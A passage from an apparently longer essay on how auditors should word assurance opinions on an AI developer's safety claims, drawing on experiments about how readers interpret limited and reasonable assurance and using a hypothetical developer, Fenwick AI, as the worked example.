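> Fenwick AI engaged us to examine claim B, which assumes that 5% of attackers would persist for 120 days. The only support given for this assumption is a classified government assessment, which the government did not allow us to read. We could not evaluate the assumption or the harm estimate that depends on it, so we give no conclusion on claim B.

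The PCAOB's sample disclaimer similarly begins "We were engaged to examine" instead of the ordinary report's "We have examined". It also covers other assumptions that depend on the one the accountant couldn't evaluate. Fenwick might have an excellent source for the 5%, but readers have no independent reason to believe it.

In both cases, the auditor could still give the conclusion on test results, because it doesn't depend on the number or patience of attackers. That conclusion should come after the bad news, with a sentence explaining that accurate test results aren't enough to support claim B. The auditor could also leave the opinion on claim A unchanged.

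Fenwick might prefer a softer opinion, such as "the safeguards are sufficient, except for the estimate of the number of attackers". American rules forbid such an opinion on a forecast with an unreasonable assumption, and it would be at least as misleading here. Fenwick's harm estimate comes largely from multiplying several factors together, so a reader can't remove the number of attackers and keep the rest.

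### How readers understand levels of assurance

Careful wording helps only if readers understand it. Researchers have tested this mainly on companies' sustainability reports, which usually cover the past, so their results are an imperfect guide to how people would read an opinion on AI safety.

Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025), in *Managing Expectations*, gave 117 MBA students and 110 experienced auditors a fictional electronics company's report on its water use. The students stood in for private investors. Each participant saw an auditor's report with either limited or reasonable assurance, then rated their confidence in the company's information from 1 to 11.

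| Average confidence | Auditors | MBA students |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | 7.52 | 7.38 |
| Limited assurance | 5.80 | 6.49 |
| Difference | 1.72 | 0.89 |

The students understood that limited assurance was weaker, but lowered their confidence only about half as much as the auditors did. With reasonable assurance, the two groups did not differ significantly. Inattention is unlikely to explain the gap, because participants had to answer questions about the report correctly before they gave their ratings. Ordinary readers who skim a report might do worse. The auditors' ratings aren't a perfect benchmark, since auditors may overestimate or underestimate their own work.

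Janvrin, Dilla and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Sustainability Assurance Report Level and Format on Investor Judgments*, found that nonprofessional investors thought a limited assurance report conveyed more assurance than a reasonable assurance report, although reasonable assurance is the higher level. This may be because "reasonable" sounds modest in everyday English, as in "reasonable food".

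Direct comparisons seem to help readers tell levels of assurance apart. *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels* (Low and Boo, 2012) describes an experiment in which readers couldn't distinguish the two levels when neither report compared them. When only the limited assurance report contained a comparison, as the rules then required, only better-informed readers saw the difference. When both reports contained one, less informed readers saw it too.

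Describing the auditor's work seems to help much less. In *Communicating Assurance Using Practitioner-Customized Procedures*, Vera-Muñoz, Gaynor and Kinney (2020) varied an assurance report on greenhouse gas emissions. Some versions included a procedure that is essential for reasonable assurance, and others explicitly excluded it. This made no significant difference to how confident readers were, but a positively worded conclusion and the label "reasonable assurance" each increased their confidence.

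The Fenwick opinion combines two levels of assurance in one report, which may also confuse readers. Sheldon (2016), in *User Perceptions of CSR Disclosure Credibility with Reasonable, Limited and Hybrid Assurances*, tested such mixed reports on a fictional drinks company's greenhouse gas emissions. Readers generally found the company's report about as credible and reliable with mixed assurance as with a single level. But Sheldon could use only 259 of the 734 people he recruited online, partly because he excluded those who failed questions about what they had read. In his first pilot, only 23 of 66 people correctly answered a question about the assurance described in the report. Many real readers of a mixed report may not notice which level applies to which conclusion.

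Sheldon also found signs that readers interpret the level of assurance differently depending on whether the news is good or bad. When the company had lower emissions than its industry, readers considered its report more reliable with limited than with reasonable assurance. When it had higher emissions, the order was reversed. The evidence was mixed, and one of his two statistical tests did not detect the first effect. But it is a reason for caution, because a report that a model is below the threshold is also good news.

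In a separate test, Sheldon showed 80 people only short extracts from the two kinds of report and found no difference in how reliable they considered the company's figures. About 20 people saw each of the four versions, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### Choosing the words

These results explain several choices in the Fenwick opinion. It uses "higher level" and "lower level" before the technical terms, since some readers misinterpret "limited" and "reasonable". Following Low and Boo, it compares the levels in both the conclusion on test results and the one on assumptions. It numbers the limits on what the auditor concluded alongside the conclusions, because readers may not change their minds after reading a description of missing work.

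Conclusion 3 is harder to word. A positive sentence such as "in our opinion, the assumptions are reasonable" would be easier to read, but Vera-Muñoz and colleagues' results suggest that it would increase confidence, which the evidence about attackers doesn't justify. However, Schelluch and Gay found that negative wording on a forecast's assumptions might confuse shareholders. The opinion therefore keeps the negative form and adds a plain sentence on how sure the auditor is.

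None of the experiments tested this exact wording. Before using it, an auditor could show the report to a few hundred people from its intended audience and ask them whether the auditor concluded that no serious harm would occur. If many say yes, the auditor should rewrite the report.

### Do the caveats leave anything useful?

A critic could object that the opinion depends on too many assumptions, limits and dates to help anyone make a decision. A customer who wants to know whether Fenwick 3 is safe will not find a yes or no answer in it.

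But Fenwick could have failed at any step. The auditor might have found that the company tested an earlier version of the model, made an error in its harm estimate or ignored its own incident log. Outsiders can't check these things themselves. The opinion also helps them see what to question. A regulator with its own intelligence on attackers could use it to check the estimate of 50 attempts, and a customer could look up whether the report has expired.

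The critic is right about some possible opinions. If a developer set its limit at 1,000 extra cases of severe harm a year, or included an assumption such as "the safeguards will work", almost any model would pass. An auditor should refuse to examine such claims. A good check before accepting the work is to ask what realistic finding would lead to an adverse opinion. If the auditor can't think of one, readers would learn nothing from the opinion.

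### Will readers take any signature to mean "safe"?

Many people may read the auditor's name but not the opinion. *The audit expectation gap* (Quick, 2020) reviews the long-standing problem that people who rely on audited accounts expect more from auditors than auditors can reasonably deliver. Fenwick's marketing staff could make this worse by announcing that "independent auditors have approved our safeguards".

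Leaving out the audit would not necessarily make readers more sceptical. Of the 94 people in Sheldon's study who read the drinks company's emissions figures without an assurance report, 82 thought someone had verified the figures to some extent, and 69 thought the level of verification was at least medium. Readers of an AI developer's safety report might make the same assumption. An auditor's report at least gives readers who look for it accurate information about what was verified.

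Trust in auditors' reports also varies with the subject. In Schelluch and Gay's study of forecasts, auditors trusted the forecasts more than users did and believed they had more responsibility than users gave them, the reverse of the usual gap. People may already be wary of claims about the future, but we don't know whether they are equally wary of claims about AI.

The auditor can reduce the risk of misuse through the contract. AUASB guidance lists the auditor's consent to the use of a report in a public document as one of the terms the two sides may agree on. Fenwick's auditor could make its consent conditional on the company publishing all five numbered parts together, and could reserve the right to correct misleading summaries in public. Journalists or customers could still shorten the opinion to "safe", so some of the objection remains. It is strongest for products aimed at the general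 public and weaker when the main readers are regulators and insurers, who have staff to read the whole report.

### Would findings without an opinion be more honest?

The alternative to an opinion is an agreed-upon procedures engagement. The AUASB classifies this as a non-assurance service because the report contains only factual findings. One of the board's examples is a report on earnings-per-share calculations.

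For Fenwick, such a report might contain findings like these:

- We reran 50 of the 200 hacking tasks, and 49 gave the same result.
- We compared the tested model with the released model, and the files were identical.
- We timed the company's response to ten staged jailbreaks, and it blocked nine within 30 days.

Leaving the auditor's judgment out of the report has advantages. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether 5% is a reasonable estimate of patient attackers, and readers can't mistake that judgment for a fact. Experts might prefer the raw findings.

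However, most readers would have to do the hardest part themselves. If they read that all 3,000 attempts to get past the safeguards failed, they would need to work out that the success rate could still be 0.1% and decide whether that was low enough. They would also need to notice which procedures were missing. In research by Vera-Muñoz and colleagues, readers did not adjust their confidence even when a report explicitly excluded an essential procedure. Since the auditor and the developer agree on the steps beforehand, the list may also leave out the weakest part of the claim, even if every statement in it is true.

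An opinion also reflects evidence that a list of findings can't easily convey. Fenwick's auditor may have read confidential incident reports, questioned the staff who estimated attackers' numbers and heard objections to their estimates. The auditor can weigh all this and report a conclusion without publishing details that would help attackers. A findings report could include only the details that are safe to publish.

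If the developer's framework states a limit and the developer has written down its assumptions, the auditor can give an opinion and attach the main findings for experts to check. If the framework promises only "sufficient" safeguards, the auditor has no criterion for an opinion, and the honest option is to report findings until the developer sets a limit.
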